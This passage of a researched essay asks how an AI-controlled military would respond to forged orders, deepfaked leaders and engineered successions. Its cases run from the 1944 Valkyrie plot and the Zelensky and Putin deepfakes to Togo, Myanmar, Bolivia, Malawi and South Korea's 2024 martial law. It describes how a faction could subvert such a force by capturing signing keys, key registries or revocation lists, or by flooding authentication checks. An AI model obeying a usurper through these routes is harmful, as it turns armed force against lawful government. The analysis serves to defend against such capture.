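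The call took the most important unit in Berlin away from the conspirators, but Remer's soldiers did not defeat them. Heinemann found that the soldiers took about five hours to reach the conspirators' headquarters, a ten-minute walk from Goebbels's residence. By then some staff officers in the building had demanded an explanation from Olbricht, received no convincing one, armed themselves and overpowered the conspirators. Lancaster University's *CWD Honorary Researcher Publishes Article on Hitler Assassination Plot*, an English summary of Heinemann's findings, explains that Nazi propaganda preferred to credit a fanatical Nazi rather than undistinguished desk officers.

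Elsewhere, delay was the main reason the conspirators' orders failed. They had not taken over the radio stations, which were reporting Hitler's survival from about 5 p.m. District headquarters needed time to decode the telexes, so the announcement of Hitler's death often arrived together with the denial, and most commanders waited. A signals officer in the conspirators' building began holding back their messages. Some orders did take effect, especially in Paris, where the army stripped the Gestapo and the SS of power for several hours, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*.

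Jander judges that the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". An AI force could make that formula true. If the Reserve Army's units had been machines with a rule to deploy on a Valkyrie order from its headquarters, every district would have moved within minutes, with no one to hold back a telex or ask Olbricht what was going on. They would also have turned back at the first valid counter-order from Hitler, which he could send because the conspirators had left his lines of communication open. The outcome would have depended almost entirely on who could get messages through.

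The officers' doubts on July 20 saved one of the most murderous regimes in history. Checking whether an order is genuine protects whoever holds the office, deserving or not.

### What Remer could learn from a telephone call

Remer's call with Hitler convinced him for several reasons besides the sound of Hitler's voice. The conspirators' case rested on Hitler's death, so a live conversation with him disproved it. A recording could not have responded to Remer. Goebbels, whom Remer knew to be a minister, had placed the call from his own residence to Hitler's headquarters, so an impostor would have needed control of the other end of the line. The voice also sounded right, though Remer had met Hitler only once, when he received a medal eight months earlier, and would have known the voice mostly from the radio.

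In 1944, imitating a leader's voice would have taken a gifted mimic. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and hours of recordings of every head of government are public. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners real voices and AI copies of them. Listeners took a copy and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognized an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Someone in Remer's position would therefore probably accept a copy. A live reply is little proof that the caller is real, because AI voice systems can now hold a conversation.

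The route of the call is still useful evidence. If an officer looks up the number of a headquarters and dials it, an impostor has to control that headquarters or its telephone exchange to take the call. Remer instead relied on Goebbels to make the connection. If Goebbels had been one of the conspirators, the call would have given Remer no useful evidence.

An AI force could check the route of a message more strictly than Remer did, and social awkwardness wouldn't keep it from doubting a minister. But checking takes time, and armies want AI partly for its speed. Nearly three hours passed between Remer's alarm and his call. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

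### Faked leaders in public crises

On March 16, 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) says that the same message appeared that day in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, and that users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, spread it further. According to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), the channel announced that hackers had broken into its ticker and the website. Zelensky called the messages a childish provocation in a short video reply.

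The fake failed partly because it was badly made, which an attacker could fix. One journalist who tracks such videos ranked it among the worst he had ever seen. The other reasons depended on the victims. Ukrainian officials had been warning for weeks that Russia might spread manipulated videos, according to NPR's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), and Zelensky was free to answer. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, which studies digital attacks, told Fortune (2022) that the video "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast".

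On June 5, 2023, radio stations in Russia's Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, near the Ukrainian border, broadcast an address in a voice very like Vladimir Putin's, which was probably artificial. The voice said that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions. VOA (2023) reports that it also declared martial law, a general mobilization and the evacuation of civilians, while The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) reports that it announced a "state of emergency". The Mir station said the intrusion lasted around 40 minutes, and Semafor reports that the address also appeared on television. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that hackers had broken in and that the authorities had regained control.

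Like the telex of 1944, the false Putin address reported an attack, declared an emergency and then gave instructions. It was also believable, since DW notes that some residents had been leaving areas near the border in the preceding days. Ukrainian troops did enter the Kursk region fourteen months later. A force that tested messages for plausibility could easily have accepted this one, and a force that trusted official broadcasts would have had no reason to check further, because real broadcasters carried the false address.

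In December 2025, an AI-generated video in the style of a television news report announced a coup in France led by a colonel. It drew more than 12 million views on Facebook, and Meta, which owns Facebook, at first declined to remove it. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had written to him in alarm to ask what was happening. There was no coup, as anyone in Paris could see, and the head of state's country presumably had an embassy there that could have checked.

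In all three cases, the people the fakers impersonated or claimed to have overthrown were free and could deny the story within hours. A faction carrying out a real coup would try to arrest the leader before sending the false message, or at least cut the leader's communications, as Voigt did at the post office and the 1944 conspirators failed to do. A force that relies on prompt denials to expose fakes is therefore weakest during a real coup. None of the three fakes targeted a military unit's orders, so they are better evidence of how quickly a public can correct a false report than of how soldiers or machines would react to one.

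### Gabon, where the message was real

People can also disbelieve a genuine message. President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell seriously ill on a visit to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and stayed abroad for months, while his government released little information. At New Year it released a video address in which he looked stiff and spoke oddly, and opponents suggested it was a deepfake. On January 7, 2019, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, and their leader declared that the address had reinforced doubts about the president's ability to do his job. Loyal troops ended the coup attempt within hours.

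Later forensic examination found no sign that the video was fake. Bongo had suffered a stroke, which could explain how he looked. The soldiers' stated complaint was his health, so the deepfake theory was probably only one of the things that encouraged them, along with the government's secrecy.

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss true recordings as fakes, a problem the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". The conspirators of 1944 tried a version of this when they told officers that the radio reports of Hitler's survival were a propaganda lie. In 2022 some Russian commentators did the reverse and treated a fake as real, suggesting that Zelensky had posted the deepfaked surrender video himself and then changed his mind.

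A faction can use doubt about whether messages are genuine to keep a rule-bound force from acting. If the machines may act only on messages that pass an authenticity test, the faction can flood the channel with messages impersonating the president until the test becomes unreliable, or persuade whoever supervises the test that a genuine appeal for help is fake.

### How well people and software detect fakes

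People are poor at detecting fakes. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants:

| Type of fake | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Audio | 62% |
| Video | 57% |
| Images | 53% |
| Text | 52% |
| All types | 56% |

None of these averages was reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the experiments are several years old, and the software for making fakes has since improved. Participants usually knew that some of the material was fake, but an officer receiving an order would not have that warning.

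Deepfake detection software performs worse in use than in the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors performed 50% worse on video, 48% worse on audio and 45% worse on images than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts. Developers can retrain a detector on the newest fakes, but only on those that somebody has already used.

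Even a good detector would be a poor safeguard against forged military orders, because they are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forged messages and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and that one message in 10,000 is forged. Among 10,000 messages, it will probably catch the forged one but also flag about 500 genuine ones. A force that stopped at each warning would be unable to operate, and staff who overrode 500 false warnings would soon override the true one too. A faction can also try out many versions of a forgery in private and send only the best.

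### Forged emergency requests for user data

If a message's appearance is unreliable, the recipient can check where it came from. Technology companies do this when police ask for user data, and they normally want a court order or similar legal document. US law lets them hand over data without one in an emergency, when someone may be about to die or be seriously injured.

In 2021 impostors exploited that exception by breaking into the email accounts of real police agencies and sending companies forged emergency requests. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given them customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Some of those involved were apparently teenagers. The FBI was still warning companies about such requests in November 2024.

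The requests passed the companies' check because they came from real police email accounts. No judge reviewed them, because the emergency exception exists to avoid waiting for one. An employee who doubted a request also had to consider that it might be real and that someone could die if the company delayed. An AI force would need a similar exception, because a city under attack cannot wait for a court to open, and an impostor would naturally claim an emergency. The attacker in the Beanstalk theft also used the emergency procedure.

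Recipients who are free to ask questions can detect forged requests better. A company can call the police station at a number it already knows, and an employee presumably did this for some of the requests that failed. Researchers have begun to test how well AI models resist someone who merely claims to hold an office.

### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature is a much stronger check on where a message came from than an email address. The signer has two matched numbers, called keys, and keeps the private key secret but publishes the public key. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to test whether the signature fits the message.

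A small example shows how RSA, one common signing method, works. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The recipient raises 29 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the message. If someone changes the message to "5", the recipient still gets 2, which does not match, and knows that something is wrong. Anybody could work out the private key in this example, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical.

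A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact message. That would have exposed several of the deceptions above, but not all of them:

| Case | What the deceivers relied on | Would a signature check have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Köpenick, 1906 | A captain's uniform | Yes, because Voigt would have had no key |
| Witzleben's telex, 1944 | The name of a field marshal without a command | Yes, if the army had withdrawn his key |
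| Orders in Fromm's name, 1944 | Fromm's own office and staff | Probably not, if his chief of staff could use the key |
| False Zelensky and Putin addresses | Access to real websites and broadcasters | Yes |
| Emergency data requests, 2021 | Access to real police email accounts | Only if the police kept the key out of the hackers' reach |
| Bongo's address, 2019 | Nothing, since the video was genuine | Hardly, because people also doubted his fitness to govern |

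In Gabon, a signature could have shown that the president's office released the video, but the office would have signed it whether Bongo was well, incapable or dead.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer was entitled to give the order. President Yoon could have signed his declaration of martial law with a valid key, and it would still have lacked the countersignatures that the constitution requires. Nor does a signature prove that the signer acted freely, since a key works the same way under coercion. A signed statement that the capital is under attack can be false. A copied order keeps its valid signature, so each order needs a serial number or an expiry time to prevent reuse.

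Developers of AI agents face the same gap in ordinary business. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody technically authorized it, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the system acts.

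This would let a machine check more than a signature, for example whether the defense minister's powers extend to the parliament building. But a faction that controlled the registry could change the powers listed there, and its orders would then pass the legal check as well as the signature check. An AI force that used such a system would need to protect the registry as carefully as the keys.

### From forging orders to holding the key

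Good digital signatures are so hard to forge that a faction will instead look for someone who can sign. This is an improvement because the faction has to take more risk. Voigt needed only a uniform, and the hackers who faked Putin's address could stay anonymous and far away. A faction that needs the defense minister's key has to bribe, threaten or recruit the minister, an aide who handles the key, or the technicians who issue and replace keys. Any of them may report it, and the attempt leaves witnesses.

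The number of such people can be small, however. Stauffenberg became Fromm's chief of staff less than three weeks before the coup. With two colleagues, he locked Fromm up and used his authority for an evening. Many of the people who received the orders wondered why Fromm would give them, which limited what Stauffenberg could do. Machines that accepted Fromm's key would not have provided this check. Requiring several people to sign would make such a takeover harder, unless the faction could find them all in one building.

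States also need a way to cancel a key when someone steals it or an officer turns traitor. Hitler's headquarters did the equivalent in 1944, when it sent word that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, now commanded the Reserve Army and that nobody should carry out Fromm's orders. Yet after loyal officers had freed Fromm, he took charge again, sentenced Stauffenberg and three others to death, and had soldiers from the guard battalion shoot them around midnight. Properly designed machines would have checked the list of valid keys before firing and rejected his order.

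Cancelling keys protects the state only while the right people control the process. A faction that controls it can instantly cancel the lawful president's key, and every machine will then treat the president's real orders as forgeries. The list of valid keys also has to change whenever an office changes hands, so a faction that can create a vacancy may get a genuine key for its own candidate.

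## Hurried and engineered successions

A succession changes who may give all later orders, whereas a forged order moves a force only once. A faction whose candidate becomes president no longer needs to forge orders or make threats, because the president appoints the defense minister and can declare emergencies.

A succession is also hard to check while it is happening. The person best able to deny that the presidency is vacant is the president, who by then may be dead, under arrest or out of the country. A faction can remove the president itself, as Honduran soldiers did in 2009 when they flew theirs to Costa Rica. The succession rules may also be unfamiliar if they have not been used for decades. Togo's president had been in power for 38 years when he died in 2005. Malawi's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry* (2013), written after a succession crisis in 2012, warned against assuming that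 people in high office know the constitutional order.

Suppose a force must obey "the person sworn in under the constitution". Software can check a record to see whether someone took the oath, but it is harder to check whether that person was entitled to take it. A simple machine would look only at the record, while a more careful one would also read the constitution.

### Togo, February 2005

Under Togo's constitution, if a president died, the speaker of the National Assembly took over and had to organize an election within 60 days. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died on February 5. According to *Togo MPs pave way for new leader*, the speaker, Fambaré Natchaba Ouattara, was on his way home from Paris when the news came out. Togo closed its borders. The Associated Press reported that the military named Eyadéma's 39-year-old son, Faure Gnassingbé, president within hours of the announcement.

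On Sunday, the assembly supplied a legal basis for Faure's presidency. Deputies dismissed Natchaba and elected Faure as speaker, which entitled him to the post he already held, according to JURIST's *Togo revises constitution to allow succession by son of late President* (2005). They then amended the constitution so that he could serve out his father's term, until 2008, without an election. Agenzia Fides' *Togolese parliament holds special session* reports that the late president's party held 72 of the 81 seats.

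On Saturday night, either kind of machine would have refused Faure, whom Togo's army accepted. But the lawful successor was abroad and had taken no oath, so the force would have had no living commander. By Sunday evening Faure was the speaker and the amended constitution let him govern, so even the careful machine would probably have accepted him once he took the oath. To refuse him, it would have needed to apply the constitution as it stood when Eyadéma died, just as Beanstalk's software would have needed to use an earlier vote count.

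The facts were public almost immediately, but the succession went ahead. The head of the African Union called it a military coup. The European Parliament (2005) condemned the Sunday session as a hasty attempt to legitimize the seizure of power retroactively. Under this pressure, the assembly met again on February 21 and undid its amendments. Faure stepped down on February 25.

The reversal was only partial. Natchaba's dismissal stood, so the interim presidency went to a new speaker, Bonfoh Abass. Faure returned as president in May after winning an election. A machine that followed the restored constitution would have obeyed Abass, although he was speaker only because the deputies had removed the man entitled to succeed.

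### Myanmar, February 2021

Myanmar's army drafted the 2008 constitution, which contains a route to military rule. Under article 417 the president can declare a state of emergency after coordinating with the National Defence and Security Council. Article 418 then transfers legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief. The army needed a president willing to sign the declaration. President Win Myint belonged to the National League for Democracy, which had won 79.5% of the elected seats in parliament in November 2020. The first vice-president, Myint Swe, was a former general whom the military had nominated.

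On February 1, the day the new parliament was due to open, soldiers detained Win Myint. The military declared Myint Swe acting president under article 73, which covers a vacancy through "resignation, death, permanent disability or any other cause". He convened the security council and handed power to the commander-in-chief by declaring a one-year emergency over alleged election fraud.

An opinion piece in The National, *Myanmar's coup was legal and therein lies Aung San Suu Kyi's problem*, argues that these steps were legal because a sitting vice-president may become acting president. Noel's brief for International IDEA, *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar*, makes a more detailed case against them. It argues that "any other cause" cannot include an arrest without legal basis, because the constitution has its own procedure for removing a president, impeachment by parliament.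 Criminal charges could not explain the vacancy either, since they came on February 3, two days after the military had relied on the vacancy.

Noel also finds that the security council did not meet properly. Five of its eleven members were civilians, and only the military's side attended, because some of the others were already in detention. A separate article on regional emergencies expressly allows the military members to meet alone, but article 417 does not. The president must also inform parliament, and Myint Swe did not. The old parliament's term had ended on January 31 and the new one's had not begun. Noel thinks the army probably chose the date for this reason. According to JURIST's *The Constitutional Fiction of Myanmar’s Coup* (2021), the commander-in-chief went straight to the provision that gives him full powers, skipping the steps that lead to it.

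Noel's reading is stronger, mainly because the literal one would let anybody able to arrest a president create a vacancy. But the words "any other cause" are in the text, and a machine that applied them literally would have accepted Myint Swe's authority as soon as soldiers detained Win Myint, then the commander-in-chief's as soon as Myint Swe signed power over to him. The army could have commanded the force within the day.

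A machine that required evidence could have done better by checking ordinary records. It would have found no resignation letter, death certificate or notice to parliament, and the attendance list would have lacked the civilian members. It would then have stayed loyal to Win Myint, who had no way to send it an order. That would have been better than obeying the generals, but they had their own army, and a loyal force that stayed in its barracks would have given them little trouble.

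The public learned of the arrest the same morning, and legal experts questioned the emergency that day, but Win Myint, the one person who could say whether the presidency was vacant, could not be reached. Frontier Myanmar's *Tatmadaw seizes power under state of emergency to rule for a year* reported that day that nobody had heard from him since his arrest. His account came out in October 2021, when his lawyer described his testimony in court. He testified that officers had asked him to resign on grounds of ill health in the hours before the coup, and that he had refused, saying he was well.

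### Bolivia, November 2019

In Bolivia the main facts were public from the start, yet people still disagree about who was entitled to succeed President Evo Morales. He resigned on November 10, after protests over a disputed election and after the head of the armed forces publicly called on him to step down, and then left the country. The vice-president and the leaders of the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies were next in line. All three belonged to his party, the Movement for Socialism (MAS), and also resigned.

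On November 12 Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, tried to persuade enough MAS legislators to attend for the assembly to have a quorum. Police and soldiers were guarding the building, but no MAS member came, according to the consultancy Kreab (2019). The opposition minority in the Senate chose her as Senate leader anyway, and she declared herself interim president. The constitutional tribunal endorsed her the same day.

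The tribunal acted through a communiqué, which eju.tv's *Ayuda memoria* (2019) quotes. The communiqué relied on the principle that the executive's work must not be interrupted. It also cited a 2001 declaration about the succession clause of Bolivia's previous constitution, whose wording the tribunal considered similar.

Her critics argue that the whole sequence rested on an invalid vote. WOLA (2019), a human rights organization in Washington, stresses the lack of a quorum and describes Morales's resignation as forced. *The Resignation of Bolivia’s President*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that he formally remained president until parliament accepted his resignation, which it could not do while MAS stayed away.

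Her defenders see that boycott as the problem. If a quorum is essential, a party that has lost the presidency can keep the office empty by staying away. A commentator quoted in the AFP report *Los retos de la nueva presidenta Añez en una Bolivia todavía convulsa* (Burgoa, 2019) concedes that the succession skipped "some formalities" but maintains that it had a constitutional basis and that the crisis required a political decision. That argument is reasonable for a country with nobody in charge, but it is dangerous to build into an AI force's rules, because anyone able to cause a crisis could then use it to excuse a missing vote.

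The tribunal's record doesn't settle whether its judges followed the law in 2019 or sided with whoever looked likely to win. The Due Process of Law Foundation (DPLF) had long criticized Bolivia's weak judicial appointments and the submission of some courts to political power. Its clearest example was a 2017 decision that allowed Morales to run for re-election indefinitely, although voters had rejected this in a referendum. Yet the court that critics considered subservient to Morales endorsed his opponent within two days of his fall.

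Under a strict reading of the rule, the force would have kept answering to Morales after November 10, and his party could have prolonged this indefinitely with a boycott while he was abroad. Under a rule that deferred to the tribunal, the force would have switched to Áñez on the evening of November 12. A machine that looked for a judgment might not have switched on the basis of a communiqué, but the tribunal could easily have issued its decision in another form.

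The courts later changed direction twice. MAS won the 2020 election, and in June 2022 a court sentenced Áñez to ten years in prison over the way she had taken office. In November 2025 the Supreme Court annulled the conviction and released her, days before a government from outside MAS took over. The timing doesn't prove anything about the judges' motives. But a force that followed the latest ruling would have had to obey Áñez as its commander in 2019, treat her as a usurper in 2022, and drop the accusation in 2025.

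### Malawi, April 2012

Under section 83 of Malawi's constitution, the vice-president takes over for the rest of the term if the president dies. Section 85 lets the cabinet elect an acting president from among its members, but only if the vice-presidency is vacant too.

President Bingu wa Mutharika had fallen out with his vice-president, Joyce Banda. His party expelled her in 2010, and she founded another, but she kept her office. He collapsed on April 5, 2012, and was dead when he reached the hospital. Senior ministers there, including his brother Peter Mutharika, the foreign minister, then tried to keep Banda out. The commission's report allows a comparison of what officials knew and what the government told the public:

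| Time | What officials knew or did | What the government told the public |
|---|---|---|
| April 5, about 11:25 a.m. | The president arrived at the hospital dead | Nothing |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Doctors had informed senior ministers of the death | Nothing |
| 8 p.m. | The body was still in Malawi | He was ill and would fly to South Africa for treatment |
| April 6, from 9 a.m. | Ministers decided to challenge Banda's succession in court | Nothing new |
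| Close to midnight | Two ministers signed affidavits for the case | Banda was not eligible, and news of the president would follow |
| April 7, 8 a.m. | The attorney general had dropped the case | The president was dead |
| From 4 p.m. | Banda took the oath | The ceremony was public |

As part of the concealment, the president's physician left the body connected to medical equipment, and the flight papers for South Africa gave the passenger's name as Daniel Phiri. Private radio stations reported from the hospital on the first day, and foreign media were reporting the death on April 6. A force that relied only on official announcements would have been among the last to learn that its commander-in-chief was dead.

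An oath check would also have failed. Under the constitution, a president holds office until the successor takes the oath, so for more than two days the president on record was a dead man, and anyone with his key could have given orders in his name. A machine that had been told of the death and applied section 83 would have obeyed Banda immediately, but the people who knew of the death were hiding it.

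Calling him ill also helped the ministers legally. If a president is incapacitated, the vice-president can act only after independent doctors certify it and a majority of the cabinet signs a declaration. If the president dies, the vice-president succeeds automatically. The false announcement therefore gave the ministers a way to block the succession, whether or not they realized it.

They planned to treat the vice-presidency as vacant because Banda had formed an opposition party. The draft court order would have stopped anyone from swearing her in and authorized the cabinet to elect an acting president and vice-president at once, with a full hearing five to seven days later. Ministers intended to choose Peter Mutharika. The legal argument was weak because the late president had himself left the party that got him elected, as a government lawyer who drafted the papers had pointed out. But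 if a judge had signed the order and the chief justice had administered the oath, a rule-bound force would have had a court ruling, a cabinet vote and a new president on record.

People refused to cooperate at several points. The justice minister and another senior minister would not sign the affidavits. The attorney general advised that the succession was clear, let his office prepare the case anyway, then threatened to resign if forced to file it. A private lawyer turned down the job on April 7. An AI army would not have replaced any of these people, so a similar plot would still have had to get past them.

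It would have replaced General Henry Odillo, the army commander. According to the commission, on the first evening a minister asked him whether the army could take over if the plan led to violence, and he refused. The next day Banda telephoned him for assurance that the army would respect the constitution, and he sent two senior officers to her residence to salute her. The commission found that this significantly changed the course of events. Its account of the request should be read with some caution, because Banda appointed the commission, and Peter Mutharika and the others present denied that anyone had asked for a takeover. The police chief supported Odillo's account, though more clearly when the commission recalled him than at first. The Nation's *Treason case against Mutharika, others discontinued* reports that prosecutors later charged Mutharika and several colleagues with treason,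 but dropped the case after he won the presidency in 2014 because a sitting president is immune.

Odillo recognized Banda a day before she took the oath, when the government had not yet admitted the president's death. A machine that required the oath first could not have done that. Malawi's police chief seems to have applied a similar rule to the machine's. According to Odillo, he hesitated to attend Banda's press conference on April 7, saying she was not yet commander-in-chief.

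Togo's army also acted before the oath, and it chose the president's son, Faure. A rule requiring forces to wait for proper papers would have kept Togo's army from helping Faure on that Saturday, but it would also have kept Malawi's army from protecting Banda on that Friday. Whether such a rule helps or harms depends on whether commanders would pick the right person without it.

### How quickly allegiance could change

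Delay sometimes gives people time to object, and Malawi is the best example. The affidavits were ready around midnight on April 6, but the court had closed, so the lawyer put off filing until morning. By then the attorney general had made up his mind. Civil society groups, a former president and the Malawi Law Society had no formal role in the succession, but in the two days between the death and the oath they all publicly called for the constitution to be followed. South Africa's government, which had no formal role either but had the body, reportedly warned that it would announce the death itself if Malawi did not.

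In Togo, objections took almost three weeks to force Faure out, and he was back within months. In Myanmar, the army whose allegiance was in question made the arrests and confined elected members of parliament to their guesthouses, so extra days would have helped very little. In Bolivia, the parties had two days without a president in which to negotiate, and the negotiations failed. Delay seems to help mainly when the objectors are free, can find out what is happening, and can reach somebody who has not yet committed troops.

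An AI force could remove that interval. If it takes its commander's name from an official register, the whole force can change allegiance within seconds of a clerk updating the entry. In Togo, if the clerk had recorded Faure as president after the vote, this would have happened on Sunday night, when most foreign governments had barely reacted. Human soldiers can follow a new president quickly too, as Togo's did, but he has to worry that some will change their minds as objections mount. Machines bound to the register would keep obeying him until somebody changed the entry again. Before then, Faure could have ordered them to guard the assembly and keep out the deputies who restored the old constitution.

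Speed could also protect the lawful successor. If Malawi's force had recognized Banda at the moment of death, the ministers would have had nothing to gain by hiding it. Immediate recognition also seems to be the intent of the constitution, which the commission reads as leaving no moment without a head of state. But someone would first have had to report the death to the register. The commission held that the Office of the President and Cabinet, under the chief secretary, Bright Msaka, had the duty to announce it. Msaka spent the first afternoon at the hospital with the ministers, and that evening his office produced the statement that the president was ill.

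A mandatory waiting period before any change of command would restore some of the lost time, but the force would remain under the old commander's key during the wait. In Malawi, that key would have belonged to the dead president, and Msaka and the ministers would have been closest to it.

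## What human officers did when orders came with legal cover

Malawi's army commander recognized the lawful successor before she took the oath, and Togo's army backed the late president's son before he had any legal claim. In both countries, officers had to choose whom to support without valid legal documents to rely on. Officers face a harder decision when a sitting president issues the order through the usual channels and backs it with a decree.

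South Korea's martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, is the best-documented example, because courts have since tried commanders from the army chief of staff down to a colonel. President Yoon's declaration lacked legal grounds and proper cabinet deliberation, but an officer who got a telephone call at 11 p.m. could not know what had happened in the cabinet meeting.

### The generals in Seoul

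Most of the generals at the top did what Yoon wanted. In September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five of them of playing key roles in an insurrection (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026), a Korean court report, gives the findings on each.

| Commander | Sentence | What the court found |
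|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years | Discussed the plan with Yoon beforehand and wrote a memo that included the arrest of 14 people |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | 15 years | Wrote a plan the day before to blockade the National Assembly, then passed on the order to drag members out |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence Command | 12 years | Planned to detain election officials, although his command has no power to investigate in peacetime |
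| Park An-su, army chief of staff | 10 years | Became martial law commander that night, issued the decree banning political activity and asked the police to close the Assembly |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | 9 years | Sent special forces into the Assembly and took the leading part in trying to stop the vote |

Park's conduct is the most relevant to a rule-bound force. The court found too little evidence that he had helped plan anything. He received an appointment and a decree that evening and acted on them. He did forbid the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds, which the judges counted in his favor. The police also acted on the decree, shutting everyone out of the Assembly, including its members. They had first confirmed that the decree existed, as a rule-bound force would, but had not checked whether martial law could lawfully restrict the legislature.

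### The colonels

Some lower-ranking officers refused or stalled. Flights through Seoul's airspace needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command. The first request to bring in special forces by helicopter came at 10:46 p.m., 19 minutes after the declaration, and Kim refused entry three times because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), a column by a Seoul National University professor, puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. The helicopters arrived at 11:40, so the troops still had 82 minutes before the Assembly voted.

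Military lawyers also objected. When Yeo wanted troops to seize the election commission's servers, the counterintelligence command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues told him that a search without specified criminal allegations would break the constitution and the Martial Law Act. At the Army's 1st Corps, the legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal because martial law itself was unconstitutional. Won writes that the 1st Corps sent no troops, while other corps did.

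*조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reconstructs Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's less clear-cut response almost minute by minute. Between 12:32 and 12:36 a.m., Yoon called Lee Jin-woo three times and told him to have soldiers carry the Assembly members out of the chamber, four soldiers to each member. At 12:42 Lee passed the order to Cho, whose unit included counter-terrorism troops. Cho said he understood. About a minute later he called back and asked Lee to reconsider, saying that his unit could not do this alone and that Lee should talk to the special forces commander. By then fifteen of Cho's soldiers had climbed the wall into the Assembly grounds, but he testified that he never passed the order on to them.

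Cho later told prosecutors that he did not know the law but clearly felt he should not do this. The objection he had raised with Lee, however, was about logistics. An officer who doubts an order can raise a practical difficulty without accusing a superior of a crime, and the superior can back down without admitting to one. An AI system built to state its true reason for refusing could not offer a practical difficulty in place of its real objection, though it would also have less need to.

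Cho is best known for telling a second group of soldiers not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. The 50 soldiers reached the bridge at 1:04, two minutes after the Assembly voted, and Cho told them to wait at about 1:20. These times do not support the claim in an Asia News Network opinion piece, *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, that his decision was one of those the Assembly needed to adopt its resolution. He did keep a larger force away during the three hours before Yoon gave in. Those hours mattered because a president can ignore such a vote, as one did in 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

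The same opinion piece contrasts generals who tried to carry out Yoon's orders with field commanders who balked, and suggests that age explains part of the difference, since officers in their forties and fifties may hold different assumptions about democracy. The contrast is real but has exceptions. *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고* (윤, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a court sentenced two field commanders who had led troops at the Assembly. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces unit, got 12 years in prison, and Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who led an airborne brigade, got 10.

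Many soldiers did not refuse their orders but did not try very hard to carry them out. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), an Assembly security officer recalls holding on to two soldiers as they pushed past the staff. Heavily armed special forces could have overcome him quickly if they had wanted to. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki's superiors told him to drag out Assembly members and disperse the crowd. He responded passively and later testified that obedience applies only to missions that defend the nation and its people. When the court sentenced the five generals, it attributed the absence of serious force to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance.

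Some of the officers' statements about their motives deserve caution, because most of them spoke while facing prosecution or dismissal. Lee Jin-woo testified in May 2025 that Yoon had ordered him to break down the door and drag people out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*. He retracted this in December, as Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2025) reports, though the court later found that he had received such an order. Kwak testified at an Assembly hearing that Yoon had given him a similar order by telephone, as The Korea Times (2025) reports. The defense minister countered that he had told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel), which sounds much like *uiwon* (lawmakers), whereas machines would have recorded which word he used.

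### Which refusals a machine could have made

Kim Moon-sang required a stated purpose before he let aircraft in. Applying that condition took no opinion about democracy, and software could apply it too. The Diplomat (2025) calls his refusal disciplined disobedience and notes that field commanders that night had only broad, vague directives. Yoon's side seems to have been unprepared for an ordinary question, but a faction that knew an AI force applied this condition would have a purpose ready.

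O'Keefe and colleagues want a law-following AI to raise the kind of objections the lawyers raised. Any system that could read the Martial Law Act would probably have raised them in every unit at once. In Seoul, whether anyone objected depended on which legal director happened to be on duty and willing to speak. Moon's attempt to detain election officials would have failed an even simpler check, since his command had no power to investigate anyone.

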